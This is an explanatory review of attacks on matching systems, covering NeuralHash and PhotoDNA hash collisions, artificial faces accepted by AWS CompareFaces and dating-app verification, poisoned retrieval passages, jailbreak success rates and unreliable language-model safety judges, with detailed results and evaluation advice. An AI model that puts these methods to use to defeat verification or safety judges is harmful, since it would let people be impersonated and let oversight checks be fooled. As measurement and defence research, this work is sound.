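Collisions also happen without an attacker. In Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021), a search through 1.43 million ImageNet pictures found two pairs of clearly different pictures with equal codes. One pair was a nail and a ski, the other a hatchet and a worm. That is two collisions in about a trillion pairs, but if each code's 96 bits were random, even one would be practically impossible.

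Pictures of faces collide more often than pictures without people. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel computed NeuralHash codes for 202,599 celebrity photographs and found 12 collisions between clearly different pictures. They found none in an equally large set of pictures without people. When they blurred the faces heavily, the number of collisions rose to 270. For unblurred faces, 30 of the 96 bits take one of their two values more than 65% of the time, and some bits depend on one another, so the codes vary much less than 96 independent, evenly split bits would. Apple reproduced all the NeuralHash results.

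The researchers also tested PhotoDNA, Microsoft's older perceptual hash, which treats two images as a match if their hashes are within a chosen distance of each other. One pair of different faces matched at the stricter of two distances recommended by earlier research, and 32 pairs matched at the looser one. Microsoft has not disclosed the distance it uses.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel contrast their error rates with an often-quoted estimate for PhotoDNA of one false positive in 50 billion. The comparison needs care because they count a photograph as an error if it collides with any other in the collection, so their rates rise with the collection's size. A rate per pair is easier to apply to a database. The 202,599 photographs form about 20.5 billion pairs, of which NeuralHash wrongly matched one in 1.7 billion and PhotoDNA, at the stricter distance, one in 20.5 billion.

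At these rates, checking photographs against a database of a million similar faces would produce one false match per 1,700 photographs for NeuralHash and one per 20,500 for PhotoDNA, though the PhotoDNA figure is based on a single match. An account with 51,000 such portraits would average 30 false matches with NeuralHash, enough to reach Apple's threshold. This is an extreme case because real accounts and databases are more varied than a set of mostly frontal portraits. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge this limit and had not obtained access to real abuse-image data for a test.

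### After Apple dropped the plan

Apple paused the rollout in September 2021 and abandoned the plan in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple to expand encryption in its cloud backups, halts CSAM rollout* (2022). Between those dates, PhotoDNA's inventor, Hany Farid, urged Apple to revive the plan, as Hern (2022) reported in *Apple should scan iPhones for child abuse images, says scanning technology inventor*. Apple later gave reasons other than collisions. Its director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, said that scanning could give data thieves new openings and lead to bulk surveillance, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023).

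NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say its current purpose is undisclosed. A new version seems to have been on Macs since early 2024, with very similar false-positive rates. PhotoDNA remains in wide use, and both the European Union and the United Kingdom have proposed scanning on users' devices.

Apple has also been sued for not scanning. In *Amy v. Apple*, victims of abuse argued that leaving known detection tools out of iCloud was a design defect. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* (2026) reported in July that a US court had dismissed the complaint. The court held that Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what their users post, covers the choice of whether to use NeuralHash or PhotoDNA. The plaintiffs can now take the case to a federal appeals court.

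## Faces that pass a commercial face-matching service

Apple planned to have people look at matching photographs before it acted on them. Many face-matching systems act on the score alone, for example to open an account or unlock a door. An attacker can get past such a system with a picture that doesn't look like the right person, as long as the system accepts it.

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, measured how often such attacks succeed at thresholds meant for high-security use. They attacked three openly available face recognisers and CompareFaces, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that compares the faces in two images.

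### False match rate

The false match rate, also called the false accept rate, is the share of different-person pairs that a system accepts at a given threshold. To set a threshold, an operator decides what rate is tolerable, scores many different-person pairs, and picks the lowest threshold that keeps the rate within that limit. A stricter threshold also rejects more same-person pairs. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes curves for this purpose in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017), and notes that the rate varies with the ethnicity, age and sex of the people compared.

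Kim and colleagues wanted thresholds with a false match rate of one in a million for the open recognisers, but each of their test sets has at most 3,500 different-person pairs, too few to measure such a low rate. They therefore drew 4,096 people from another collection, used one photograph of each, and compared every pair. This gives about 8.4 million pairs, of which about eight can reach the threshold at the target rate. They repeated the draw 1,000 times and averaged the results.

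CompareFaces returns a similarity score from 0 to 100, and the customer chooses the threshold. The default is 80, and AWS recommends 99 where accuracy is important. AWS does not publish the formula for the score, which is not a cosine similarity. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026), 300 pairs of different people had an average score of 0.94, and none scored above 10. A sample this small shows only that the false match rate is probably below 1.22%. In *Rekognition face matching*, AWS cites a larger test by the laboratory iBeta. Using high-quality photographs and a threshold of 95, iBeta found a false match rate of at most 1.2 in a million in each of six demographic groups.

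### One hundred scores per target

Kim and colleagues compare a fixed set of artificial faces with the target's photograph and use the scores to estimate the target's embedding in their own recogniser. They then turn that estimate into a picture of a face. This takes 100 scores per target, while the attacks by Razzhigaev and colleagues took between 20,000 and 300,000 queries. That count of 100 excludes some preparation, which an attacker has to do only once for all targets.

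The table gives the share of faces that CompareFaces accepted as the target. LFW and AgeDB appeared in earlier sections, and CFP-FP pairs frontal photographs with profiles. *Scores Tell Everything about Bob* (Kim, Tan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the older attack, which also uses 100 scores. The 2026 team reran it on the same version of the service.

| Test set | Attack | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 99 |
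|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 2024 | 21.13% | 9.27% | 0.33% |
| LFW | 2026 | 99.90% | 99.83% | 92.80% |
| CFP-FP | 2024 | 14.91% | 6.49% | 0.14% |
| CFP-FP | 2026 | 99.87% | 99.84% | 95.24% |
| AgeDB | 2024 | 15.53% | 6.60% | 0.17% |
| AgeDB | 2026 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 96.87% |

Raising the threshold from 80 to 99 nearly eliminated the older attack's successes but lowered the new attack's success rate by only three to seven percentage points. With 60 scores instead of 100, the new attack still succeeded nearly 100% of the time at thresholds of 80 and 90. At a threshold of 99, it rarely succeeded with fewer than about 50 scores.

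These results are consistent with iBeta's, which cover only ordinary photographs. At iBeta's rate of 1.2 false matches per million comparisons, someone who submitted 100 ordinary photographs of strangers would have about one chance in 8,300 of a false match. Kim and colleagues also made 100 comparisons per target, but they used the scores to construct a new face.

On LFW, with thresholds set for one false match in a million, the attack's success rate against the three open recognisers ranged from 32.63% to 89.27%. The lowest rate was against ViT-KPRPE, which differs most from the attackers' own recogniser in design and training. The next table shows how ViT-KPRPE's threshold affects the match rate for genuine pairs and the attack's success rate.

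| False match rate | Cosine threshold | Genuine pairs accepted, LFW | Attack faces accepted, LFW | Genuine pairs accepted, AgeDB | Attack faces accepted, AgeDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.246 | 99.67% | 99.96% | 95.03% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.301 | 99.60% | 99.63% | 91.83% | 99.90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.520 | 95.43% | 32.63% | 32.03% | 50.33% |

The strictest threshold may be higher than it should be. From one in 100 down to one in 100,000, each tenfold cut in the false match rate raises the threshold by about 0.05, but the final cut, to one in a million, raises it by 0.22. The other recognisers show a similar jump. Only about eight pairs determine the last threshold, so a few photographs of one person filed under two names would be enough to cause the jump. In that case, the true threshold is lower, and the attack would succeed more often than the bottom row shows.

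### Higher scores than a genuine photograph

Kim and colleagues describe the faces as visually dissimilar to their targets, yet CompareFaces gave some of them higher confidence than a second genuine photograph of the target. They judged the dissimilarity by eye, from the examples they print, and report no test with viewers. They also don't say how many of the faces look unlike their targets or how often one scored higher than a genuine photograph.

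The high scores are less surprising given that each attack face is made to match one particular photograph and is scored against that same photograph. A genuine pair consists of two different photographs, which may show the person from different angles or at different ages. This is why, in the bottom row of the table above, ViT-KPRPE accepts more attack faces than genuine pairs on AgeDB but far fewer on LFW, where the two genuine photographs are more alike.

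It is less certain how little the faces resemble their targets. In 2024, Kim, Tan and colleagues argued from transfer tests and measures of image similarity that their reconstructions captured features that identify the person. Biometric Update called the pictures "similar-looking" in its trade report on that work, *Alarming gains in face reconstruction from biometric templates made by researchers*. The two methods are closely related, so a panel of viewers would provide better evidence than either team's impression.

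Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, made faces that match a target but appear to be of a gender or ethnicity chosen by the attacker. An attempt counted as a success only if the recogniser accepted the face and a separate classifier confirmed the chosen trait. When the targets were photographs of women and the generated faces looked male, the success rate against Amazon's CompareFaces was 93.87% at a threshold of 80 and 13.70% at 99. The classifier in this test was also Amazon's, and no people judged the faces, but a mismatch in apparent gender is easier to verify than a general lack of resemblance.

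### Gaining acceptance and recovering information

Shahreza, Hahn and Marcel (2024) distinguish two kinds of harm from a reconstructed face. It threatens security if it lets an attacker into the system, and privacy if it reveals the person's race, gender and age. An attack's success should be measured differently for each.

An attacker who wants to learn what someone looks like needs a real likeness, and the attacked system's score is poor evidence of one, as with the faces recovered from embeddings. An attacker who wants to be let in only needs the system to accept the face. If a service admits anyone who scores 99, the attack's success rate is the share of faces that score 99, whatever an independent critic concludes. If people see no resemblance between an accepted face and the target, the service has made a false match, but the attack has still succeeded.

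CompareFaces accepted the 2025 faces even though the attacker chose their apparent gender, so a face can pass without revealing the target's gender. But a picture that viewers fail to recognise may still carry some information about the person, and so may the estimated embedding used to produce it. Kim and colleagues' 2026 results show that the faces were accepted, but not how much an attacker would learn about the target.

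### When the score is not the only check

The argument holds only if the service's score decides the outcome. Often it doesn't, and then the success rate at a threshold of 99 is an upper limit on how often the whole attack works.

A guard who sees both pictures may reject a face that CompareFaces accepts. AWS suggests that customers who verify identities check submitted images by hand, require high scores, or both. For police work, AWS's *The facts on facial recognition with artificial intelligence* calls human judgement necessary. But AWS also says that an employee badge combined with a 99% face match needs no human review, so someone with a stolen badge would not have to fool a guard. Where there is a guard, the attacker may prefer a more realistic picture. The successful faces measure only 128 by 128 pixels, and when Kim and colleagues used a generator that makes sharper ones, the success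 rate on LFW at a threshold of 99 fell from 92.80% to 53.92%. How often a guard would accept either kind is unknown.

A check that a live person is present is a different obstacle. CompareFaces receives images as files, which is how Kim and colleagues submitted theirs. A customer can add Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness, which examines a video selfie and returns a frame to compare with an identity photograph. The attacker would then have to show the artificial face to a camera, perhaps as a print or a mask. Kim and colleagues concede that this could distort the face or trigger a detector, and they did not test it. They argue that the weakness in the recogniser remains, and that someone could combine their attack with existing spoofing methods. That is possible, but the 92.80% figure does not apply to a system with a camera.

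A live check gives little protection if the artificial face is the stored picture instead, because a real person takes the check. In 2025, Kim and colleagues made faces from their own selfies and uploaded them as profile photographs to the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. They then took the live check themselves, and the app matched them to the false photograph and gave the account a verification badge. They describe the attack as only partially effective on Tinder. In October 2025 Match Group, Tinder's owner, announced that it was bringing a new mandatory check, Face Check, to the United States. The published tests came before that announcement and don't show whether Face Check would stop such faces.

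A second recogniser would stop some of the faces. How many depends on how often it accepts faces that the first has already accepted, as with Apple's second hash. The 2025 study includes a test with two open recognisers on LFW, using looser thresholds than the 2026 study. Of the male-looking faces made with scores from the first recogniser, 97.29% succeeded against it and 64.57% against the second, so at least 61.86% passed both (97.29 + 64.57 − 100). On FairFace, a more ethnically varied set of photographs, only 28.03% succeeded against the second recogniser at the same threshold. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues also found that their reconstructed faces could get into systems that use another recogniser. Nobody has reported how many of the faces that score 99 on CompareFaces would pass a second service.

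Old results may become obsolete when the model changes. The 2024 attack succeeded on 29.6% of AgeDB targets at a threshold of 80, but on only 15.53% when the 2026 team repeated it. They suspect that a newer version of Amazon's model explains the difference, though their reimplementation may also have contributed. Their new attack succeeded on the version they accessed in March 2026. An update might invalidate a stored picture, but an attacker who can still obtain scores could make another using 100 comparisons. AWS advises customers to retest after changes to the service, but a retest with ordinary photographs would not reveal this weakness.

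### Defences

The simplest defence is to return only "match" or "no match", because the attack depends on exact scores. Kim and colleagues did not test this defence, and they point out that a developer or other insider might still see the scores. The 2025 study adds that hiding the scores might conflict with European rules on explaining automated decisions.

The 2026 team tested two training methods as defences, both at a false match rate of one in a million. Spreading the embeddings more evenly cut the attack's success to 41.33%, compared with 89.27% and about 85% for two ordinary recognisers of the same architecture. A method from the 2025 study, which draws photographs of the same person closer together so that the threshold can be stricter, cut it to 0.13%. Kim and colleagues don't report how many genuine pairs the defended recognisers accept. They also kept their own recogniser unchanged,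 and an attacker who trained one by the same method as the defended system might do better.

Training recognisers to resist small perturbations had mixed results in 2025. The attack never succeeded against four recognisers trained this way, but at the threshold used they accepted only 13% to 52% of genuine pairs. Faces made without any scores from these recognisers succeeded up to 12% of the time, so the zero success rate overstates the protection. A fifth recogniser, with a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations, accepted 84% of genuine pairs, but the attack succeeded against it 76% to 91% of the time. The guarantee covers small changes to a photograph, so it does not apply to these faces, which are entirely new pictures.

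Kim and colleagues report no response from Amazon to the 2026 attack. Biometric Update's article on the 2024 attack, which also targeted CompareFaces, includes no comment from the company either.

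## What the cases share, where they differ, and what makes a check independent

In all seven cases, the attacked model rated the optimised inputs very highly. The table compares one main result from each case with another evaluator's result, where there was one.

| Case | What the search optimised | Attacked model's verdict | Independent check | Its verdict | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
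| Face recovery | Grey faces built from blobs | Mean cosine 0.90 (ArcFace) | FaceNet | Mean cosine 0.45 | No |
| Model inversion | Faces from a generator | High confidence in the intended name | Second classifier; Gemini | Accepted 91%; accepted 28% | Four people, on a sample |
| Model metamers | Images and sounds, starting from noise | Same label as the original | Other networks | Mostly failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard network | Yes, 390 people, with similar results |
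| Image encoders | Nearly blank images | Target first for 93.9% (OpenCLIP ViT-B/16) | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | Target first for 1.1% | No |
| Text retrieval | 50 short passages | In the top 20 for 99.4% of questions (Contriever) | Contriever-ms | Under 0.5% carried over | No, though three experts judged passages from a later attack |
| Image hashes | Harmless photographs | Same code as the target for 90.8% (NeuralHash) | None on these pictures | Unknown | No |
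| Commercial face service | Artificial faces | 92.8% accepted at a threshold of 99 (CompareFaces) | None on these faces | Unknown | No |

The verdicts are on different scales, so the table doesn't rank the attacks. It does show that researchers have rarely asked people to judge the optimised inputs, and only the metamer study used a large panel.

The nearly blank, dotted canvases that Gupta and colleagues made for one version of OpenCLIP almost never matched their target under another version, while two classifiers accepted 89% and 74% of the failed model-inversion reconstructions that Ho and colleagues gave them. In both tests, an image counts as a match only if the intended target ranks first, among 1,000 captions in the first test and 530 people in the second. Chance alone would produce a match in about 0.1% and 0.2% of cases, so different chance levels can't explain the gap.

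### Shared data and shared task

The inversion classifiers were trained on the same photographs, but the metamer results showed that shared training data alone is not enough to make optimised inputs carry over between models. Contriever-ms even started from Contriever's weights, yet hardly any poisoned passages carried over between the two.

A shared task is not enough for the images to transfer either. Both versions of OpenCLIP match images with captions, but the target reached the smaller-patch version's top five for 2.0% of the dotted images made with the larger-patch version, and 3.9% in the other direction. Chance is 0.5%. Between OpenCLIP and DINOv3, which learned a different task, the figures were 0.8% and 2.1%, so belonging to the same family helps a little.

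The inversion classifiers all have to choose from a fixed list of names, with no option to reject them all. Gemini has that option and accepts far fewer reconstructions, but it also differs from the classifiers in data, design and size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the list.

Ho and colleagues' tests of defences show that reconstructions may not transfer even when the data, task, generator and attack stay the same. When the attack targeted an ordinary ResNet101, the second classifier accepted 82.7% of the reconstructions that Gemini rejected. Changing only how the attacked network was built or trained cut this to between 14.9% and 40.7%. Part of the drop may come from a weaker search, since the defence with the lowest figure also makes the attack harder to run.

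### Agreement between models outside their training data

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a more general account. They distinguish attacks that change the input from attacks that change a network's internal numbers directly. Suppose one network computes

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is its internal representation of input x and w a list of weights. A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The Qs cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every input, and any altered input affects both equally. But adding δ to the internal representation changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ). If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions and δ is the best attack on the first network, the effect on the second is typically about √(2/(πH)) times as large. For 512 dimensions,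 that is about 3.5%, and it is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

They also trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Changes to the pixels misled the other classifiers nearly as often as the attacked one, but changes to an inner layer mostly failed to transfer.

This distinction doesn't explain the dotted images, which change pixels and still fail on another encoder. A rotation of the embedding space can't explain them either, because each encoder compares the image with its own caption embeddings, and rotating images and captions together leaves every cosine unchanged. The two versions of OpenCLIP must therefore differ in how closely they match dotted canvases to captions.

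That is less surprising than it sounds, because the proof assumes networks that agree on every possible input. Training only pushes encoders to agree on the kinds of picture they learn from, and gives them little reason to agree about a white square with 430 altered colour values. Errors may therefore be more likely to transfer between models when the search stays among images like those both models learned from. This would fit most of the cases, but nobody has tested it directly.

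### The image prior

A face generator limits the search to face-like images, and Ho and colleagues' results allow a partial test of its effect. They ran several attacks twice, changing the generator but keeping the same attacked network and second classifier. One generator was trained on other faces from CelebA, the collection that also supplied the private photographs, and the other on FFHQ, a separate set of portraits. The table shows how many of the reconstructions rejected by Gemini were accepted by the second classifier.

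| Attack on VGG16 | Generator trained on CelebA | Generator trained on FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| PLG-MI | 99.49% | 88.49% |
| LOMMA | 90.70% | 61.55% |
| KED-MI | 69.80% | 41.33% |

The rate was 9 to 29 points lower with FFHQ in all seven pairs of setups that allow this comparison. The classifiers' shared data and task did not change, so the prior must matter. The second classifier also accepted fewer of the reconstructions that Gemini accepted, so changing the generator lowered its acceptance rate in general.

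Other cases are consistent with this. Replacing blobs with refined eigenfaces raised the recovered faces' scores much more under FaceNet than under ArcFace, where scores had little room to rise. Lukas and colleagues found that natural-looking metamers usually transfer best, except those from transformers that resist perturbations. They suggest that the transformers' metamers keep natural textures but lose fine details that other networks need.

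A generator provides a useful prior only if the search stays among input numbers that produce natural pictures. Freiberger and colleagues searched through the decoder of Stable Diffusion and still produced an unrecognisable pattern, because a decoder can turn unusual input numbers into unusual pictures.

### The search method

Each row of the table above uses a different attack, and the rates differ by up to 47 points within a column. PLG-MI, which has the highest rates, requires the attacked network to stay confident after random cropping, rotation and colour changes. LOMMA adds models to the search to reduce overfitting. Both methods favour images whose score doesn't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. But the attacks may also train their generators differently, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the search.

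The dotted images, at the other extreme, are fragile. When Gupta and colleagues halved an image's resolution and then restored it, the encoder used in the search ranked the target first for only 14.1% of the ImageNet captions, down from 93.8%. For the Flickr30k captions, the rate fell from 82.8% to 1.6%. An image that fails on its own encoder after such a small change is unlikely to work on a different one, so some of the failure to transfer may reflect this fragility rather than differences between encoders. A fairer transfer test would use dots optimised to survive resizing and compression.

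A search that swaps tokens can overfit the poisoned passages to one retriever, but not by making them fragile to resizing, since text isn't resized.

Two experiments would help separate the explanations further. The first would run the dot search against a face classifier and test the results on a second classifier trained on the same photographs. This keeps the shared data and task but removes the prior. The second would search a photograph generator's outputs for matches under one version of OpenCLIP and test them on another version. This adds a prior to a pair of encoders that otherwise show almost no transfer.

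The evidence so far shows that neither shared data nor a shared task is sufficient, and that the prior and the attacked network's training both affect the rate. It doesn't separate the effect of the prior from that of the search method, or the effect of the shared photographs from that of the shared list of names.

### What a check can share with an attack

A check is independent of an attack if the attack's false matches are no more likely to pass it than ordinary non-matches are. Anything the check and the attack share is a reason to doubt that the check is independent.

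**Weights.** Collisions transfer well between two hashes that use the same underlying network. A retriever may be a further-trained copy of another, though in Contriever's case few attacks transferred.

In model inversion, the second classifier is trained on the same data and for the same task as the attacked network. A judge that can answer "none of these people" has a different task, even if it was trained on the same photographs.

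A check loses its independence when the attacker includes it in the search, as Wu and colleagues did with GPTCache's second model. A check can also influence the search indirectly. Kim and colleagues turn estimated embeddings into faces with a network called SPNet, which they trained to produce faces that a second recogniser would match to the original photograph. That recogniser never scored the attack itself, but its role in training would make it a poor test of the results. Researchers who use a check to choose when to stop, or which settings to keep, also reduce its independence, though to a lesser degree.

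If two systems preprocess a picture by shrinking or cropping it in the same way, neither can detect what that step discards. But different preprocessing can make a check look more independent than it is, because fragile inputs stop matching the target after any change.

Such a list shows where to look for trouble but not how much there is. Kim and colleagues' attack, for example, relies on the observation that well-trained face recognisers arrange faces in nearly the same pattern, even when trained separately. To see how much the remaining mismatch weakens an attack, they ran the older 2024 attack on a recogniser that differed from the attacker's own in data, design and training loss, and then on the attacker's own. The mean cosine between the target and the reconstructed face was 0.33 for the different recogniser and 0.46 for the attacker's own. The attacker queried the target system in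 both cases, so this isn't pure transfer, but it shows that separately trained recognisers still have much in common.

### Measuring independence

Measuring a check's independence directly requires two rates. The first is the share of optimised failures that the check accepts, where a failure is an input that the reference judgement rejects. The second is the share of unrelated natural inputs that it accepts under the same rule. Ho and colleagues report both rates for model inversion, and the published results allow a similar comparison for two other checks.

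| Check | Optimised failures | Accepted among them | Accepted among unrelated natural inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, second classifier | Reconstructions by PPA | 89.04% | 0.94% |
| MaxViT, second classifier | Reconstructions by PPA | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Reconstructions from ten setups | 22.88% | 4.41% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | Nearly blank images | 1.1% | 0.1% |

In the last row, all the dotted images are assumed to be failures, because nobody showed them to people. The 0.1% is calculated by assuming that the caption is chosen at random. Exactly one of the 1,000 captions ranks first for any photograph, so a random caption has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

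The ratio of a check's acceptance rate on optimised failures to its rate on ordinary inputs is misleading. MaxViT's rate rises 336-fold on optimised failures and InceptionV3's only 95-fold, yet MaxViT accepts fewer of them. OpenCLIP's rate rises 11-fold and Gemini's about fivefold, although OpenCLIP accepts almost none. The rate on optimised failures determines how many failures a study will count as successes. The rate on ordinary inputs shows how good the check would have looked if tested only on those inputs.

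The measurement also needs the share of true matches that the check accepts, because a check that rejects everything has no false positives. All three rates apply only to the attack that produced the inputs. The same second classifier, FaceNet112, accepted from 41% to 99% of the failures in Ho and colleagues' setups, so a rate measured on one attack can't be used for another.

The sample must also be large enough. If a check accepts none of n failures, its true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 failures. The natural inputs should include lookalikes as well as random strangers, since a reconstruction may pass just because it has the right hair and face shape.

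### Independent models also make mistakes

A model not used in an attack can still be wrong in either direction. Gemini accepted many faces that people rejected, and other networks often misclassified metamers that looked natural.

Language models that judge text have similar problems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges that decide whether another model's answer is harmful. It used equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time. One widely used judge's accuracy ranged from 45% on answers from Llama-3.1-8B to 58% on answers from a Gemma model. Good results on ordinary validation data had not predicted this. Both figures come from plain requests with no attack, so optimised prompts can't be the only cause of the errors.

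Uninvolved face recognisers can also disagree widely with one another. In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) examined collections of artificial faces that developers use to train recognisers without real people's photographs. The collections protect privacy only if the generator doesn't reproduce the real people it learned from. Earlier studies measured this "identity leakage" by finding the closest real photograph to each artificial face and counting the pairs whose similarity was above a threshold.

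Borsukiewicz and colleagues repeated the test with five recognisers, setting each threshold to accept 0.1% of different-person pairs in LFW. When they compared one dataset, HyperFace, with the real faces in CelebA, they measured leakage of 0.3% under IResNet18, 57.4% under TransFace and 97.4% under EdgeFace, none of which had been used to optimise the HyperFace faces.

The thresholds were equivalent on LFW but evidently not on these faces. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs, and each artificial face could match any of them. If all pairs were independent, 0.3% would imply one match per 67 million pairs and 97.4% would imply one per 55,000, about 1,200 times as many. Both rates are far below the nominal one in 1,000.

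Averaging the five recognisers' scores gave 8.8%, but adding recognisers can't correct a second problem, the lack of a baseline for comparison. For all nine artificial datasets, nearly every face "leaked" from two large real collections, including collections that the generator had never used. With hundreds of thousands or millions of photographs to choose from, almost any face has a close match.

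Borsukiewicz and colleagues therefore compare each artificial face's closest real match with each real person's closest match among other people. Their score, Scaled Overlap, is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen artificial face has the closer match. A score of 50 means that artificial faces are no closer to real people than real people are to one another. HyperFace scored 0.2 against CelebA. Another dataset, CemiFace, scored 93.3 against one of its sources when they compared each person's average embedding. They also found that five of the 55 images for each CemiFace identity were copies of real photographs, which confirms the leakage suggested by the high score without relying on any recogniser's threshold. However, the score describes a whole dataset, so HyperFace could still contain a few leaked faces despite its low score.

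### People, language models and encoders as judges

| Judge | Cost | Chance level | Agreement | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | High, so samples are small | 6.25% with 16 categories, 33% with three faces, no fixed level for yes or no | At least three of four people agreed on 72% of reconstructions | Divided on hard images |
| Language model | About $0.0003 per question | No fixed level for yes or no | Two versions of Gemini gave success rates of 28.4% and 29.1% | Accepted 15% or 23% of reconstructions that people rejected; ChatGPT-5 often refused |
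| Disjoint encoder | About 0.2 milliseconds of computing per score | Depends on the threshold or number of candidates | From 0.3% to 97.4% for one dataset | May share data or task; thresholds don't carry over |

The cost differences are large. Ho and colleagues judged 71,880 reconstructions with Gemini for about $21, but showed people only 300.

Agreement figures need a baseline too. If four people each answer "yes" with probability p regardless of the image, at least three of them agree with probability

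1 − 6p²(1 − p)²

The share of images on which at least three of the four raters agree is never below 62.5%, the value expected if all four toss coins. The observed 72% is only a little higher, so it is weak evidence that the raters saw the same thing. The raters weren't simply guessing, because Gemini, judging separately, accepted 95% of the images they accepted and only 23% of those they rejected. But some of Gemini's apparent errors may be the panel's. The number of unanimous verdicts would be more informative than the number on which at least three raters agreed.

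As judges, the two Gemini versions accepted similar shares of the images, but they may not have accepted the same images. Comparing their verdicts image by image would show whether they did.

The cheapest valid design probably combines human and automatic judges. A panel labels a few hundred images, including some its members disagree on, and researchers use those labels to measure a language model's or an encoder's errors for each attack. The automatic judge then labels the remaining images, and researchers correct its count for judge error. Forced choices among lookalikes suit the panel better than yes-or-no questions because they have a known chance level.

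### Choosing a measure for the attacker's aim

The right judge depends on the attack. If the attacker only needs to get past one system, as with CompareFaces, the correct measure is whether that system reports a match at its working threshold.

If the attacker wants private information, the evaluation should measure how much they learn beyond what they could have guessed. For text, that might be the share of names recovered. For faces, a panel of people can test whether acquaintances could recognise the person, and a recogniser trained on other photographs can test whether someone could link the face to an online profile. A face can pass one test and fail the other, and each result should be compared with the result for random faces from the same generator.

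If the attacker wants to deceive people, only a test on people, under the conditions in which they would encounter the input, can show whether the attack works. Someone scrolling on a phone looks less carefully than a study participant who expects altered pictures.

Many attacks have more than one aim. Someone who plants colliding photographs needs the hash to match and the victim to suspect nothing. The success rate is then the share of inputs that achieve both, which can't be calculated from the separate averages. For example, if a service accepts 93% of a set of faces and a guard accepts 30%, the share that both accept could be anywhere from 23% to 30%.

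### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and each rate measures its quantity accurately. Their examples are jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to comply with harmful requests, but the argument applies to any attack.

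Published comparisons often fail the first condition because of how they count attempts. One study reported 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival. The 89% meant that the attack succeeded with the best of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% came from a single response. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each independent attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in K = 392 attempts is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat plain requests, without a jailbreak, and counted a request as successful if any of 50 responses complied. The success rate was 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in another study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

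The same issue arises whenever a study of optimised inputs runs several restarts, or counts a success if any of 50 planted passages reaches the top 20. The number of queries also matters. Kim and colleagues limited three earlier attacks on face recognisers to about 100 queries, the same limit as their own attack, and estimated that the earlier attacks succeeded only about 1% of the time, even at a looser threshold. This comparison is fair for an attacker with 100 queries, but it doesn't show which attack would do best with the thousands of queries the older ones were designed for.

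The second condition fails when a judge's error rates differ between the systems or attack methods being compared. Suppose an attack truly succeeds half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On one system it accepts 90% of true successes and 30% of failures, giving a measured success rate of 60%. On the other it accepts 76% of true successes and 16% of failures, giving 46%. The systems are equally vulnerable but appear 14 percentage points apart. Equal overall accuracy is not enough for a fair comparison, so Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to report a judge's errors separately for each system and attack method.

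They also recommend defining precisely what the study measures, making sure that the quantities are comparable, and checking that the test items suit the purpose. For optimised inputs that match a target, a paper that reports a success rate should state:

- the attacker's aim, what counts as success, and who decides;
- how the researchers chose the targets, for example whether they picked the nearest ones;
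- the number of queries, restarts and finished inputs per target, and whether one success among them is enough;
- the threshold, with the share of genuine pairs and of unrelated pairs that it accepts on the same kind of data;
- everything the check shares with the attacked model, the generator and the choice of settings;
- how often the check accepts true matches, optimised failures and unrelated natural inputs, for each attack and attacked model.

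Researchers should also save the inputs and every judge's verdict on each one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that they often couldn't correct a faulty comparison afterwards without records this detailed, and they had to run new experiments for their case study.
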